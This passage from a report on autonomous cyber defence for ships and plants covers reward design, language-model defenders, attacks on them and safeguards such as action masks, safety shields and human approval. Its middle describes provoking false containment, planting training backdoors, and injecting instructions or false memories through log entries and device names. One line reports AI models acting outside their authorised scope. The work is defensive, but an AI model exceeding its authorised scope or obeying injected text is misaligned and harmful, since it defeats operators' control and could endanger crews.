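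A successor to the IPMSRL project produced the result closest to a ship. BMT installed its agents on Dstl's proxy for a Royal Navy platform management system, physical equipment that stands in for the real one. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, written shortly before the programme ended, says the team had deployed its first trained response and recovery agents there and believed this was a world first for military industrial control systems. Software between the agents and the equipment helped to compensate for the equipment's differences from the simulator.

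Frazer-Nash's closing statement, *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), calls this a world-first demonstration and says the research produced evidence that autonomous response is feasible and identified the main challenges to using it. Neither document gives a success rate, the number of attacks or the number of mistaken actions on the proxy, so an outsider cannot judge from them how safe the agents were.

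A second project put a "cyber first aid" agent from the security company Exalens on a Dstl drone. The agent analyses alerts and either triggers containment or recommends it to an operator, who need not be a security expert. Containment leaves time for a proper repair. Frazer-Nash reports that the first field trials showed successful integration, but again gives no figures.

QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how the defence company independently tested agents for the programme on a simulated military communication network with attackers and ordinary users. The company scored the agents on how well the users could still carry out their missions, then tested the best one again in a more realistic environment. An agent that kept attackers out by making the network unusable would score poorly. A comparable test for a ship would need to measure steering and propulsion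 as well as communications.

By the end, Frazer-Nash was promoting several of the programme's tools as ready to support human defenders.

### How the reward changes the risk

Most training simulators for cyber defence use "dense" rewards, which assign points to many events and actions. These values can be arbitrary. In a standard reward for Yawning Titan, a widely used simulator, an agent loses 10 points for isolating a node, loses 1 for restoring one and gains half a point for doing nothing. For a running controller, an engineer might well swap the two penalties, since isolation usually leaves the controller working while restoration interrupts it.

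With a "sparse" reward, an agent is scored only when it reaches or loses the goal. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) compared the two approaches in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They used Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 nodes, and MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 computers in which an attacker tries to reach an operational server. They trained 25 agents for each combination of reward and setting and tested each in 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

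They also introduced a fairer score, which counts the largest number of compromised computers at any point in a simulator step. A measurement at the end of the step misses an intrusion if the attacker compromises a computer and the defender restores it within that step.

In the Yawning Titan simulator, sparse rewards for an uncompromised network worked much better than dense rewards. With the larger set of actions, agents that earned a point for an uncompromised network and lost one for a completely compromised network averaged 2.0 compromised nodes, while agents trained with either of the two dense rewards averaged more than 6. A sparse reward that only punished total compromise did worst, with 10.3, because a defender receives the penalty less often as it improves and so has little left to learn from.

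The MiniCAGE results are less clear-cut:

| What the reward counts | Average compromised computers | Average in the worst 5% of cases | Restorations per episode | Successful attacks on the operational server per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clean network (sparse) | 1.29 | 3.11 | 66.3 | 0.28 |
| A clean network and harm to the server (sparse) | 1.35 | 2.93 | 75.2 | 2.56 |
| Only harm to the server (sparse) | 2.77 | 3.64 | 28.6 | 4.93 |
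| Many states and actions (dense, the simulator's default) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 85.6 | 0.03 |

Agents with the clean-network reward restored computers less often than agents with the default reward, even though their reward did not penalize restoring. They also restored mostly ordinary users' machines, while the default agents kept restoring more important ones. Bates and colleagues take this as evidence that sparse rewards can produce agents that use disruptive actions sparingly. However, the agents that lost points only for harm to the server restored least of all and defended the network worst.

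The last column matters most for critical infrastructure, and the default, dense reward did best there. The attacker succeeded against the operational server about nine times as often when the defender had the clean-network reward, and the worst cases were also worse. An owner who cares mainly about one turbine might reasonably prefer the dense reward, even though it led to more compromised computers on average and more restorations.

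Whether sparse rewards reduce restorations also depends on who moves first. When the attacker moved first in each step of Yawning Titan, agents with the two successful sparse rewards restored a node in all 100 steps, compared with 88 and 81 for agents with dense rewards. When the defender moved first, agents that earned points only for a clean network placed decoys in almost every step and rarely restored a node. Real attackers don't take turns, so Bates and colleagues recommend randomising the order. With a random order, the sparse agents restored nodes in 59 to 74 of the 100 steps, which was still less often than the dense agents.

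None of these rewards accounts for a physical process. A point for every step with a clean network would also reward a defender for keeping every controller switched off. The advice to reward the goal itself is sound, but on a ship that goal would have to include being able to steer and move as well as having a clean network. Bates and colleagues also note that sparse rewards work well partly because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network. A defender that starts work after an intruder has already spread might rarely receive a reward to learn from.

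### Language models as defenders

A language-model agent can start work without training on a simulator of the plant. It receives the alerts, a description of the network and the available commands as text, then writes the action it proposes. Other software carries out the action and returns the result as text. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of planning, acting and reflecting, in which the model also has a memory and can use tools such as a log search.

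Such an agent could read documents that a reinforcement learning agent never sees, such as the maintenance schedule and the ship's incident response plan. If the schedule lists a technician working on the cooling controller that afternoon, the agent could consider this before isolating the laptop. It can also explain its choice in words, although the explanation may not reflect how it made that choice.

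In the UK programme, ADSP tested off-the-shelf language models as cyber defenders without further training. Frazer-Nash reports that they showed promise as alternatives to reinforcement learning and avoided its training costs, but slow responses and limited memory held them back. A second phase was to address both problems and try more complex networks. The newsletter gives no scores and describes no test on a control system, so it provides little evidence about whether the models would isolate the right device on a ship.

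The tests by Booz Allen and Frenos do not fill the gap, because they measured attacks. Finding a route to a robotic arm takes some of the knowledge a defender needs. But a defender also has to know what the equipment can tolerate, while an attacker needs only one route that works.

Lazer and colleagues rank AI systems on five levels of autonomy. They rate the security risk as high for systems that plan and act with little oversight, and as very high for those that also learn continuously, because these are hard to audit. They cite a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to limit each agent to one stage, such as detection or recovery, so that it has fewer actions to choose from. They also describe Argos, a system in which a language model writes readable rules for spotting anomalies but takes no action itself. A model could likewise draft response playbooks for engineers to check before use, which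 seems a better fit for a power station than a model that decides what to do during an attack.

In 2026, AI developers reported that some of their models had acted outside their authorised scope. Instructing a model not to touch the engine controller is therefore a weak safeguard if the model has access to it.

### Turning the defender against the plant

An attacker can exploit a learned defender by hiding activity from it. In the IPMSRL results, when the share of alerts reaching the defender fell from 90% to 25%, its average outcome dropped from nearly always winning to little better than a draw. An attacker could have a similar effect by disabling a sensor, moving slowly or using commands that look like routine maintenance.

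The attacker can also look for situations that the defender handles badly. BAE Systems studied this for the UK programme by training attackers against defenders with fixed policies. According to Frazer-Nash, the winning defender from the competition on which MiniCAGE is based was highly exploitable by attackers that varied their strategy. Its high score had reflected the attackers in the competition more than general skill. BAE then trained defenders against a growing collection of attackers. This made the defenders harder to exploit, but the repeated training took a long time.

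Provoking the defender into harmful action may be easier than hiding from it. Suppose an intruder on the example ship cannot reach the propulsion controls but can send messages that appear to come from them. He waits until the ship enters a channel and then sends obviously malicious traffic. The defender isolates the machinery zone, which cuts off the bridge's remote control of the engine when the ship most needs it, something the intruder could not do himself.

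Co-Decyber mistakenly disconnected the distance sensor in response to an alert about one GPS module. An attacker who knew this would only need to fake that alert to make the agent disconnect the sensor. Attackers could discover such responses by experimenting on a stolen copy of the defender, and if a supplier installed the same policy on a whole class of ships, the same trick might work on all of them.

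An attacker could also tamper with the defender's training to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular signal, which ordinary tests would probably miss. The Alan Turing Institute researched ways to counter such backdoors as part of the UK programme. If the defender uses a language model, the attacker may not need access to the training, because the model's input includes text such as device names, log entries and maintenance notes. An intruder could write an instruction into any of these, or add a false record to the agent's memory that misleads it weeks later.

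The attackers in the IPMSRL, vehicle, convoy and reward experiments followed scripts or acted at random, and none gained anything by provoking a false containment. A defender can therefore score almost perfectly in such a test and still be easy to trick into a false containment. A more demanding test would reward the simulated attacker whenever the defender cut off steering, cooling or power, even if the attacker had infected nothing.

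## Restricting an agent's actions before they reach the plant

Training can make an agent cautious in situations it has practised, but in a real plant it will eventually face an unfamiliar one. Designers can therefore also limit which of the agent's actions take effect, whatever it has learned.

### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

In reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages an action but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a designer deducts 20 points whenever the agent isolates a ship's cooling controller in a narrow channel. If the agent estimates that letting an attack continue would lose it 30 points, it will isolate the controller anyway. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points makes this much rarer, but the agent may then learn to leave the controller connected in port too, where isolating it would do little harm.

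The penalty also works only during training. Once on the ship, the agent follows the policy it has learned. If the simulator never included a channel, the agent learned nothing about channels from the penalty. Many policies also pick actions at random according to learned probabilities. A policy that gives a dangerous action a 0.1% probability per step has a 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, chance of taking it at least once in 500 steps.

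### Action masks

An action mask removes forbidden actions from the agent's options before it chooses. At each step, a routine reads the state of the network, applies human-written conditions, and outputs a 1 for each permitted action and a 0 for each forbidden one.

The policy's neural network gives every action a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities proportional to e^score. Suppose isolating the cooling controller scores 2, blocking the suspicious laptop scores 1 and waiting scores 0. The agent would choose them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the mask forbids isolation, the software subtracts a huge number from that action's score, making its probability practically zero. The probabilities of the other two actions rise to 73% and 27%.

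Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, tested masks in a more difficult version of the ship simulator IPMSRL. Unlike the earlier version, it includes false alerts. In the hardest setting, each node has a 3% chance of raising one at every step, an infected node raises a true alert only 75% of the time, some alerts arrive late, and a quarter of the defender's actions fail. The masks, which drew on advice from a cyber security expert, stopped the agent from:

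- containing or eradicating on an ordinary node that had no alert;
- containing a node that it had already contained;
- eradicating or recovering on an ordinary node that it had not contained;
- acting on an ordinary node while another action there was in progress;
- recovering a critical node that was online.

The team also tried curriculum learning, training the agent on the easy setting first, then on the medium and hard ones. For comparison, it wrote a fixed playbook of containment, eradication and recovery, in that order, starting with the nodes closest to critical equipment. A score near 1 means the defender wins almost every episode.

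| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| Training with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| Curriculum | – | – | −0.569 |
| Masks and curriculum | – | – | 0.137 |
| Fixed playbook | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |

These masks served mainly to speed up learning and make the simulation more realistic. In the hard setting, the agent trained with them took less than a million steps to reach a level that training without them was still far below after 2.5 million. Wilson and colleagues leave masks based on safety to future work. The ban on containing a node without an alert prevents some false containment, but a single false alert lifts it. None of the masks depends on whether the engine is running or where the ship is.

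The playbook also beat the masked agent in the easy and medium settings. It fell behind only in the hard setting, probably because it cannot tell false alerts from true ones. Even there, the best agent averaged 0.137, far from winning reliably.

A safety mask would fail if its conditions or its information were wrong. The rule "Do not isolate the cooling controller while the engine is running" is useless if the mask reads the engine's status from a frozen signal. Wilson and colleagues point out that masks used in training must stay in place afterwards. An agent trained with a mask has never practised the forbidden actions, so if a software update dropped the mask, the agent could take actions whose consequences it never learned. In this study the mask was built into the same model as the policy, so one fault or one intruder could disable both.

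### Limits on total cost

A mask checks one action at a time, but some actions that are acceptable once would be ruinous if repeated fifty times. A cost limit caps the number of such actions over the whole episode.

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) tested such budgets in CAGE Challenge 4, a public simulator in which five agents defend a company network for 500 steps. The simulator does not model physical equipment. In each episode, Silva allowed the agents 50 restores, each of which takes a computer offline, and 20 firewall changes. At most 10 of the restores could be false-positive responses, meaning those made with no alert in view.

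During training, the algorithm uses the running totals to set a penalty for each restore, which it adjusts after every batch of episodes by 0.01 × (average restores − 50). If the agents average 355 restores, the penalty rises by about 3 points. If they average fewer than 50, it falls, though never below zero. During an episode, a guard uses the totals to block further restores once the budget is used up.

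The table compares agents of the same basic design with and without budgets. The fuller version adds features such as a prediction of how an infection might spread.

| Defender | Average restores | Episodes with more than 50 restores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0% | −6,792 |
| Trained without budgets | 355.4 | 100% | −3,979 |
| Trained with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% | −6,992 |
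| Fuller version with budgets | 48.2 | 13.8% | −8,144 |

Every learned defender without a budget exceeded 50 restores in every episode, which is strong evidence that agents do not learn to use restores sparingly when the reward does not require it. With a budget, the simpler version went over the limit in only two of 600 episodes. The fuller version averaged 48.2 restores, which was within the budget, but it still went over in about one episode in seven, so an average is a poor safety limit.

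Both budgeted defenders kept to the restore budget, but they scored worse than a defender that did nothing, so they did not protect the network. Silva argues that lower scores are worth accepting to get a defender that an owner could deploy, but this would be more persuasive if the budgeted defenders had done better than having no defender.

The violation rates in the table also cover restores only. Silva gives rates for the other two budgets from a separate trial of 100 episodes, in which a predictor screened the fuller version's actions. The agents exceeded the false-positive budget in 8% of episodes and the firewall budget in 31%. They averaged 105 firewall changes per episode, so the episodes that went over the limit of 20 must have averaged nearly 300. Five agents act at once, so several can each use the last unit of a budget in the same step, but this would explain only a small overrun.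 It is unclear why the guard did not prevent the large overruns.

On a ship, a budget would have further weaknesses. It counts restoring the controller of a running engine the same as restoring an office computer, and it would allow a single restore at the wrong moment. An intruder could also use up the budget with harmless decoy attacks, then strike when the guard no longer allows the defender to respond.

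### Limits on rate and number of devices

An owner can also limit how quickly the defender acts and how much it affects at once. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes such limits in a system of language-model agents that repairs faults in a large cloud provider's network. Malik works on networking for Microsoft Azure.

Each agent may work only on the devices assigned to it, such as those in one data centre. Caps limit how often it may act and how many devices it may affect at once. Before a repair, the software checks which services would suffer if the repair went wrong, whether enough spare equipment exists to cover the loss of the device, and whether other work in progress could make the damage worse. If a repair exceeds the limits, the software blocks it and refers it to a person.

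Malik reports that the system resolved more than 90% of well-understood faults by itself, took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases and caused no critical incident. Malik is an insider and gives neither the number of incidents nor the values of the limits, so outsiders cannot judge how much the limits contributed to these results. The faults were also mostly ordinary breakdowns, which do not adapt to the defender as an attacker can.

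The limits would transfer easily to a ship. An owner could let the defender isolate one machinery controller at a time, wait five minutes before the next, and never touch both units of a redundant pair. If the defender went wrong, the crew would lose one controller and have time to switch the defender off. But these limits slow the defender and not the attacker. Isolating five controllers would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes an AI attacker needed to cross Booz Allen's test plant. Tight limits therefore make most sense for actions that can cause an accident, with looser ones for blocking laptops.

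### Logical checking of constraints

Masks and budgets use simple conditions. Whether an action breaks a requirement such as "at least one cooling pump must remain controllable, and the generators must have 20% of their power in reserve" depends on the state of several devices at once. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver can check such requirements. This software determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.

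Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, add a solver to a learned agent's decision loop. The solver checks whether the agent can carry out its proposed action in a way that satisfies every constraint. If so, the agent proceeds. Otherwise the solver blocks the action, and the agent receives a penalty that serves only to help it learn. The agent then updates its policy and proposes another action in the same time step.

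The team simulated networks of 100 and 200 devices with anomaly detectors that use energy. The agent decided how many detectors to run and how suspicious a device had to look before the agent wiped and reinstalled it. Before each action, a solver checked that the expected energy use was within the limit and that every device kept a minimum number of detectors. The trained agent defeated the attackers in 99% of cases, and these checks raised its average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker.

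But two other constraints, on actual energy use and on the loss from reinstalling healthy devices, could be checked only after the action. The second is the one that concerns false containment. The agent could not identify the healthy devices in advance, so the check could detect a mistake only after the agent had made it. Dutta and colleagues also suggest postponing checks when there are too many to complete in time. For an engine controller, a check after the event is just another penalty. Their claim that the design guarantees the agent meets all requirements is therefore too strong.

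The agent can also learn new constraints from experience. If cutting a particular connection always causes intolerable losses, the agent learns not to cut it, but only after this has happened several times. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a ship could lose propulsion repeatedly before the agent learned the rule.

A solver can approve an unsafe action if the requirements people give it are wrong or incomplete. For example, it can prove that isolating the cooling controller satisfies every written constraint even if nobody wrote one about the standby pump.

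### An independent safety shield

A safety shield is a separate check between the agent and the plant. The agent can propose any action, but the action goes ahead only if it passes the shield. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a design called ADS-OT that is built around a safety shield. The agent's reward in ADS-OT also includes a heavy penalty for unsafe actions, but only to guide training, and Ghanem notes that such a reward "is not a circuit that prevents them".

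The defender cannot observe directly whether an intruder controls a device, so it maintains a belief *b*, a set of probabilities that it updates with each alert, login and process reading. The policy π turns this belief into a proposed action π(*b*). The shield Σ then examines the proposal and returns 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not:

- if Σ(π(*b*), *b*) = 1, the defender carries out π(*b*);
- otherwise it carries out a fixed safe action, such as changing nothing or only increasing passive monitoring.

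Every action the policy can propose must come from a catalogue that people write before deployment. Each entry lists the equipment affected, the side effects, the approval needed, the maximum duration and the way to undo the action. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough, but "Block suspicious traffic" leaves open which traffic, between which devices and for how long.

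The shield enforces five hard constraints:

1. No active scanning of fragile controllers.
2. No unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems.
3. No change to network segmentation during an emergency, unless somebody has approved it in advance.
4. No restriction of write commands (those that change a controller's settings or program) during a safety-critical recovery.
5. No action that delays control messages beyond their permitted limit.

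The shield also checks the plant's change-control rules, the required approvals and whether the action can be undone. Ghanem recommends making the shield simpler and more conservative than the agent's policy, and possible to verify separately. Its main advantage over a mask inside the agent's own program is that an engineer can thoroughly test a few dozen lines of fixed rules and does not have to repeat the work each time somebody retrains the agent.

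### One action, line by line

Suppose the example ship is on the open sea and a laptop has sent unusual commands to the cooling controller. The policy estimates an 80% probability that an intruder has taken over the controller, and it proposes to disable the controller's network port for ten minutes. The table applies Ghanem's checks to this proposal.

| Check | Isolating the cooling controller | Result |
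|---|---|---|
| Is the action in the catalogue? | Yes, with its duration, its side effects and the way to undo it | Pass |
| Does it scan a fragile controller? | No, it sends the controller nothing | Pass |
| Does it change the safety system? | No, the engine's safety system has its own sensors and logic | Pass |
| Does it change segmentation in an emergency? | It changes segmentation, but there is no emergency | Pass |
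| Does it restrict write commands during a recovery? | It blocks all commands, but nobody is restoring equipment | Pass |
| Does it delay control messages too long? | The order to start the standby pump uses this port and would never arrive | Fail |
| Has somebody approved it? | Yes, the chief engineer did so in advance for open sea | Pass |
| Can the defender undo it? | Yes, within seconds, if the engine has not yet overheated | Pass |

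One failure is enough, so the shield returns 0. The port stays open, and the defender increases its monitoring instead.

The result depends on how the programmer wrote the sixth check. A program that measures only how much later messages arrive would pass the isolation, because the isolated controller receives no messages and so shows no delay. In a simulated case study, Ghanem used a more direct rule that covers this case better: critical traffic may not be blocked without approval. Since the chief engineer has approved the isolation, that rule would also allow it, unless the approval required a standby pump that starts without the network.

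The replacement action is safe only in that it does not disturb the plant. It leaves the suspected intruder connected to the controller, and if he is closing the cooling valve, the engine will heat up until the crew or the safety system intervenes. Disabling the laptop's port might be a better fallback, since it would stop the commands without affecting the standby pump. ADS-OT's rule immediately substitutes the fixed safe action, whereas Dutta's agent would have to propose another action. Combining the two approaches, so that the shield tries progressively milder actions before resorting to the fixed one, would reduce the harm from refusals.

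### The simulated factory

Ghanem tested ADS-OT in a simulation of a manufacturer with 120 employees, three production cells and 74 networked devices, 12 of them controllers. The attacker used AI to write a convincing maintenance email, stole an engineer's password, logged in remotely and tried to change a controller's program. The safety functions were hardwired, and the defender had no access to them.

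Ghanem compared ADS-OT with three alternatives over 1,000 attack episodes: the site's existing controls, those controls plus closer monitoring of the most exposed computers, and a set of rules that triggered a response whenever an alert crossed a threshold.

| Strategy | Attacks that reached the physical process | Average time to containment (simulated minutes) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
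| Static baseline | 24.7% | 310 | 9 |
| Static risk-based controls | 13.1% | 220 | 13 |
| Rule-based adaptation | 7.1% | 145 | 22 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 90 | 11 |

ADS-OT let through less than half as many attacks as the threshold rules and raised half as many false alarms. Ghanem attributes this to ADS-OT combining weak signals, such as an odd login and an unscheduled use of engineering software, before it reacts.

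These results don't measure the shield's effect, because all four strategies obeyed the same three constraints: no scanning of fragile controllers, no changes to safety logic and no blocking of critical traffic without approval. Measuring it would require running the same policy with and without the shield and counting the dangerous actions in each case. Ghanem recommends recording safety violations and delays to critical traffic, but the published comparison includes neither, nor the number of proposals that the shield refused. The case for the shield therefore rests on its logic, which is sound but limited, and not on the 3.3%.

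### Wrong maps and false readings

In the line-by-line example, the shield blocked the isolation because the catalogue or the network map showed that the standby pump depends on the network port. If a contractor had moved the pump's start signal from its own wire to the network last year and nobody had updated the map, the shield would have allowed the isolation. A mask, a solver or a redundancy check that used the same map would fail in the same way, so adding more of them would not help. Ghanem's deployment plan starts with an inventory of equipment and connections for this reason. The most convincing check is for the crew to disconnect the controller while the ship is in harbour and see whether the standby pump starts. If it doesn't, the map is wrong.

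Falsified data is harder to deal with because the shield's own input may be under attack. Although the shield's rules are independent of the policy, in ADS-OT's equation it judges each action using *b*, the same belief that the policy used to choose it. An intruder who makes a running engine appear to be stopped could get both to accept a restart of the cooling controller. He could also make the shield refuse good actions with a false emergency signal, which would block every segmentation change that had not been approved in advance, just when the defender needed to cut him off.

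Ghanem's simulation does not test this, since it assumes reliable data from the gateways and the engineering workstation. An engine's safety system avoids much of the problem by having its own sensors. A shield could likewise use separately wired signals for the few facts that matter most, such as whether the engine is turning. This would cost more and would not cover everything, but an intruder would have to falsify two sources so that they agreed.

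### When the plant changes after the check

A correct check by the shield can also become wrong if conditions change before the command is carried out. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this the execution gap. In their example, a language model decides to restart a conveyor on an assembly line. The model takes about a second, and an operator may then have to confirm the command. If somebody pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command still arrives and could start the conveyor while a person is working on it.

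In the XAIR system, each command carries a time limit and the conditions it relies on, such as "the line is running". A gateway checks these again just before it releases the command. In tests with a pause before release, systems that checked only the command's age released every outdated command, while those that rechecked the conditions released none.

The gateway works from a copy of the plant's state, so it still missed pauses that arrived between a few and more than 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller caught them. The controller reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs every 10 milliseconds, so it can test the condition and act on it in the same cycle.

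The controller can check in two ways whether a command still fits the state of the plant. A local interlock tests whether the line is running at that moment. A "version-conditional" command carries the version number from the last check, and the controller increases its own number at every relevant change. If the number was 41 at the last check and is now 42, the controller refuses the command. This also detects when an operator has paused and restarted the line since the last check, which the interlock would miss because the line is running again.

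The number must count only changes that matter. If counted changes occur at random at an average rate of λ per second and the two checks are Δ seconds apart, the probability of refusing a valid command is 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 20 sensor updates a second and a gap of 0.05 seconds, counting every update would block 63% of valid commands, while counting only starts and stops of the line would block almost none.

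For an automated defender, the method works best for commands to the controller itself. "Restart if the engine is off" could carry the version number of the engine's status, provided the cooling controller is the device that keeps that status. If the engineer starts the engine before the command arrives, the controller rejects the command. Isolation is more difficult because a network switch carries it out, and the switch has no record of whether the engine is running or the ship has entered a channel. It would have to rely on a copy of that information, which could be out of date. D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge that when a command depends on facts held by several devices, the device that executes it can check only the facts it holds itself.

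XAIR's rule for stop commands would also need to change on a ship. XAIR releases these commands without rechecking any conditions, so that a factory can halt a machine without waiting for a database. But stopping the engine during a harbour approach may be the most dangerous command, so the owner would have to classify it as a command that needs checking. Emergency stops bypass XAIR altogether.

XAIR is a prototype tested with software controllers, and its developers do not claim that it certifies safety. It assumes that command sources may be faulty but not malicious, and it does not authenticate them. It also cannot detect a change that nobody recorded, such as an engineer closing a valve by hand.

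### Permitted actions that are harmful together

A ship may have two cooling pumps, each with its own controller. Isolating the first or restarting the second is permissible on its own because the other pump remains available. If the defender proposes both actions at once and the shield checks each against the same plant state, both pass and the engine loses its cooling. This is more likely when several agents act at the same time.

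The damage can also build up gradually. If each control message may arrive at most 10 milliseconds late and each inspection rule adds 3 milliseconds, the shield could approve four rules, one after another, that are harmless individually but together add 12 milliseconds.

Listing every forbidden combination of actions soon becomes impractical. Twenty actions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even without counting differences in order or timing. Constraining the plant's condition after an action is more practical. A constraint might be "at least one pump must remain controllable", and the shield or a solver would check it while accounting for every action already approved or in progress. Malik's check for other work in progress follows the same idea.

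The shield must also check proposals one at a time and record each approval before it checks the next. Otherwise it can approve two agents' proposals that both depend on the same spare pump. It would still miss changes that people make without recording them. If an engineer takes the spare pump apart without entering the job in the maintenance system, the shield will count the pump as available.

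## When a human must approve, and how long the defender can wait

A safety shield can reject an action that breaks a written rule, but it can't determine whether the laptop sending unusual commands to a cargo ship's cooling controller belongs to an intruder or a technician. The engineer on watch may know, or can walk over and find out, but a real intruder keeps working while the defender waits for her answer.

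### Four ways to share the decision

An owner can divide a containment decision between an agent and a person in four ways:

- Advice: the agent recommends an action, and a person carries it out or doesn't.
- Approval: the agent prepares the action but carries it out only after a person agrees.
- Veto: the agent announces the action and carries it out after a set delay unless a person objects.
- Pre-authorisation: the agent acts at once, under conditions that a person approved in advance, and a person reviews the action afterwards.

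An NCSC blog post of 20 August 2026 on autonomous AI divides human oversight differently. According to the news site DIGIT, people "in the loop" approve actions beforehand, people "on the loop" watch and can intervene, and people "out of the loop" do not review the agent's actions. Pre-authorisation fits none of these exactly, because a person decides before the action and judges it afterwards but may not be watching when it happens. Formal guidance will replace the post, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

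None of the four arrangements amounts to oversight unless the person has the right information and enough control.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | What the person must be able to do | How oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Why the agent suspects an attack, and what speaks against it | Check the evidence and carry out the action without the agent | She follows every recommendation unread |
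| Approval | What the action will disconnect, how to undo it and how long the decision can wait | Refuse, or choose a milder action | She can't predict the effects, so she agrees |
| Veto | The same, and when the delay runs out | Receive the warning and stop the action in time | Nobody sees the warning |
| Pre-authorisation | Every condition under which the agent may act, and whether the plant has changed since | Withdraw the permission at any time and reconstruct each action from the logs | Nobody revisits the permission |

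A screen that shows only "Threat detected. Contain?" gives an engineer too little information to approve containment. The engineer needs to see, for example, that isolating a cooling controller would also block the command to start the standby pump. This information should come from the network map rather than the agent's explanation, because an agent that has misjudged an alert will probably also describe it wrongly.

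The veto is the most fragile of the four because it treats silence as consent, and an engineer may be silent because they are asleep or because the intruder has disabled their alarm panel. An owner could reduce this risk by starting the delay only once somebody has acknowledged the warning, but then the agent cannot act when nobody is there. That is probably the right result for an action that could stop the engine.

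### The price of waiting

A simple calculation shows when waiting for approval is worth the delay. All its figures are illustrative.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *h* the extra harm an attacker does while the defender waits for approval, and *c* the harm done by containing a system on a false alert. Assume that the engineer decides correctly. If the alert is real, the defender contains the attack either way, so waiting adds harm *h*. If the alert is false, acting at once does harm *c*, while waiting does none because the engineer refuses.

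On average, waiting therefore costs *p* × *h* and acting at once costs (1 − *p*) × *c*. Acting at once is better when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

Suppose waiting gives the attacker time to do another £400,000 of damage. If a mistaken isolation costs £50,000, immediate isolation is justified when the probability that the alert is real exceeds 50,000 / 450,000, or about 0.11. If a mistaken shutdown costs £2 million, the threshold for immediate shutdown is 2,000,000 / 2,400,000, or about 0.83. An alert with an even chance of being real would justify an immediate isolation but not an immediate shutdown.

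The same formula gives the longest worthwhile wait. If the damage grows by £10,000 a minute, a 40-minute wait produces the £400,000 above. With *p* at 0.5, waiting more than five minutes to isolate costs more than isolating at once, because the damage by then exceeds £50,000. For the shutdown, the limit is 200 minutes. An owner who can get an answer from the engineer in three minutes has little reason to automate either action at that level of suspicion.

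Real damage seldom grows this steadily. An intruder who needs 16 minutes to reach the control zone, as in one of Booz Allen's test runs, may do almost no damage to the machinery before then and a great deal right after. In that case, the defender needs to act before the intruder gets through, and can only estimate when that will happen.

### Rare attacks and good detectors

The probability *p* depends on how common attacks are, not only on the detector's accuracy, and most activity on a control network is legitimate.

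Suppose a shipping company's detector checks 10,000 remote maintenance sessions. It performs very well, flagging 99% of the hostile sessions and only 1% of the legitimate ones.

| Hostile sessions in 10,000 | Expected true alerts | Expected false alerts | *p* | Isolate at once? | Shut down at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | No | No |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 0.50 | Yes | No |

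When ten sessions are hostile, the detector catches nearly all of them, but about ten in every eleven alerts are false. The 99% figure that a supplier might advertise therefore doesn't justify even the less disruptive action.

A second sign of attack helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose a second detector catches 90% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. In the middle row, both detectors would flag about nine hostile sessions and five legitimate ones, so *p* rises to 0.64. That is high enough for isolation but not for a shutdown. If both detectors react to the same unusual maintenance job, however, the second adds almost no evidence.

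The rate of attacks also changes. If intruders broke into another of the company's ships that morning through the same supplier, the bottom row may be more accurate than the top one. A person who has read the warning can take this into account, which a fixed permission can't, or can switch the agent to a wider permission for the day.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is danger to life. If an owner added a price for the crew's lives, a large enough commercial loss would justify an action that might run the ship aground. It is better to exclude such actions from immediate automatic use first, then apply the formula only to the rest. Averages also hide extreme losses, since a 1% chance of losing £200 million counts the same as a certain loss of £2 million.

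The formula treats alerts as if they arrived by chance, although an intruder can provoke them on purpose.

It also offers only two choices, but the defender can often sensibly take a small action while it waits. For example, it could disable the laptop's port at once and ask the engineer about isolating the whole controller. If blocking the port by mistake costs £500 and blocking it correctly would prevent the same £400,000 of damage, the threshold is about 0.1%, low enough to act on almost any alert in the table.

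Finally, the engineer may decide wrongly, so the case for requiring her approval depends on how well she judges alerts. Suppose she approves isolation for half of the false alarms and refuses it for one real alert in ten, and that an attack nobody contains costs £2 million. Waiting then costs 0.9 × £400,000 + 0.1 × £2 million = £560,000 when the alert is real, and 0.5 × £50,000 = £25,000 when it is false. The threshold for isolating without approval drops from 0.11 to about 0.04. If she approved everything, it would drop to zero, because asking her would only add delay.

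### How well people approve

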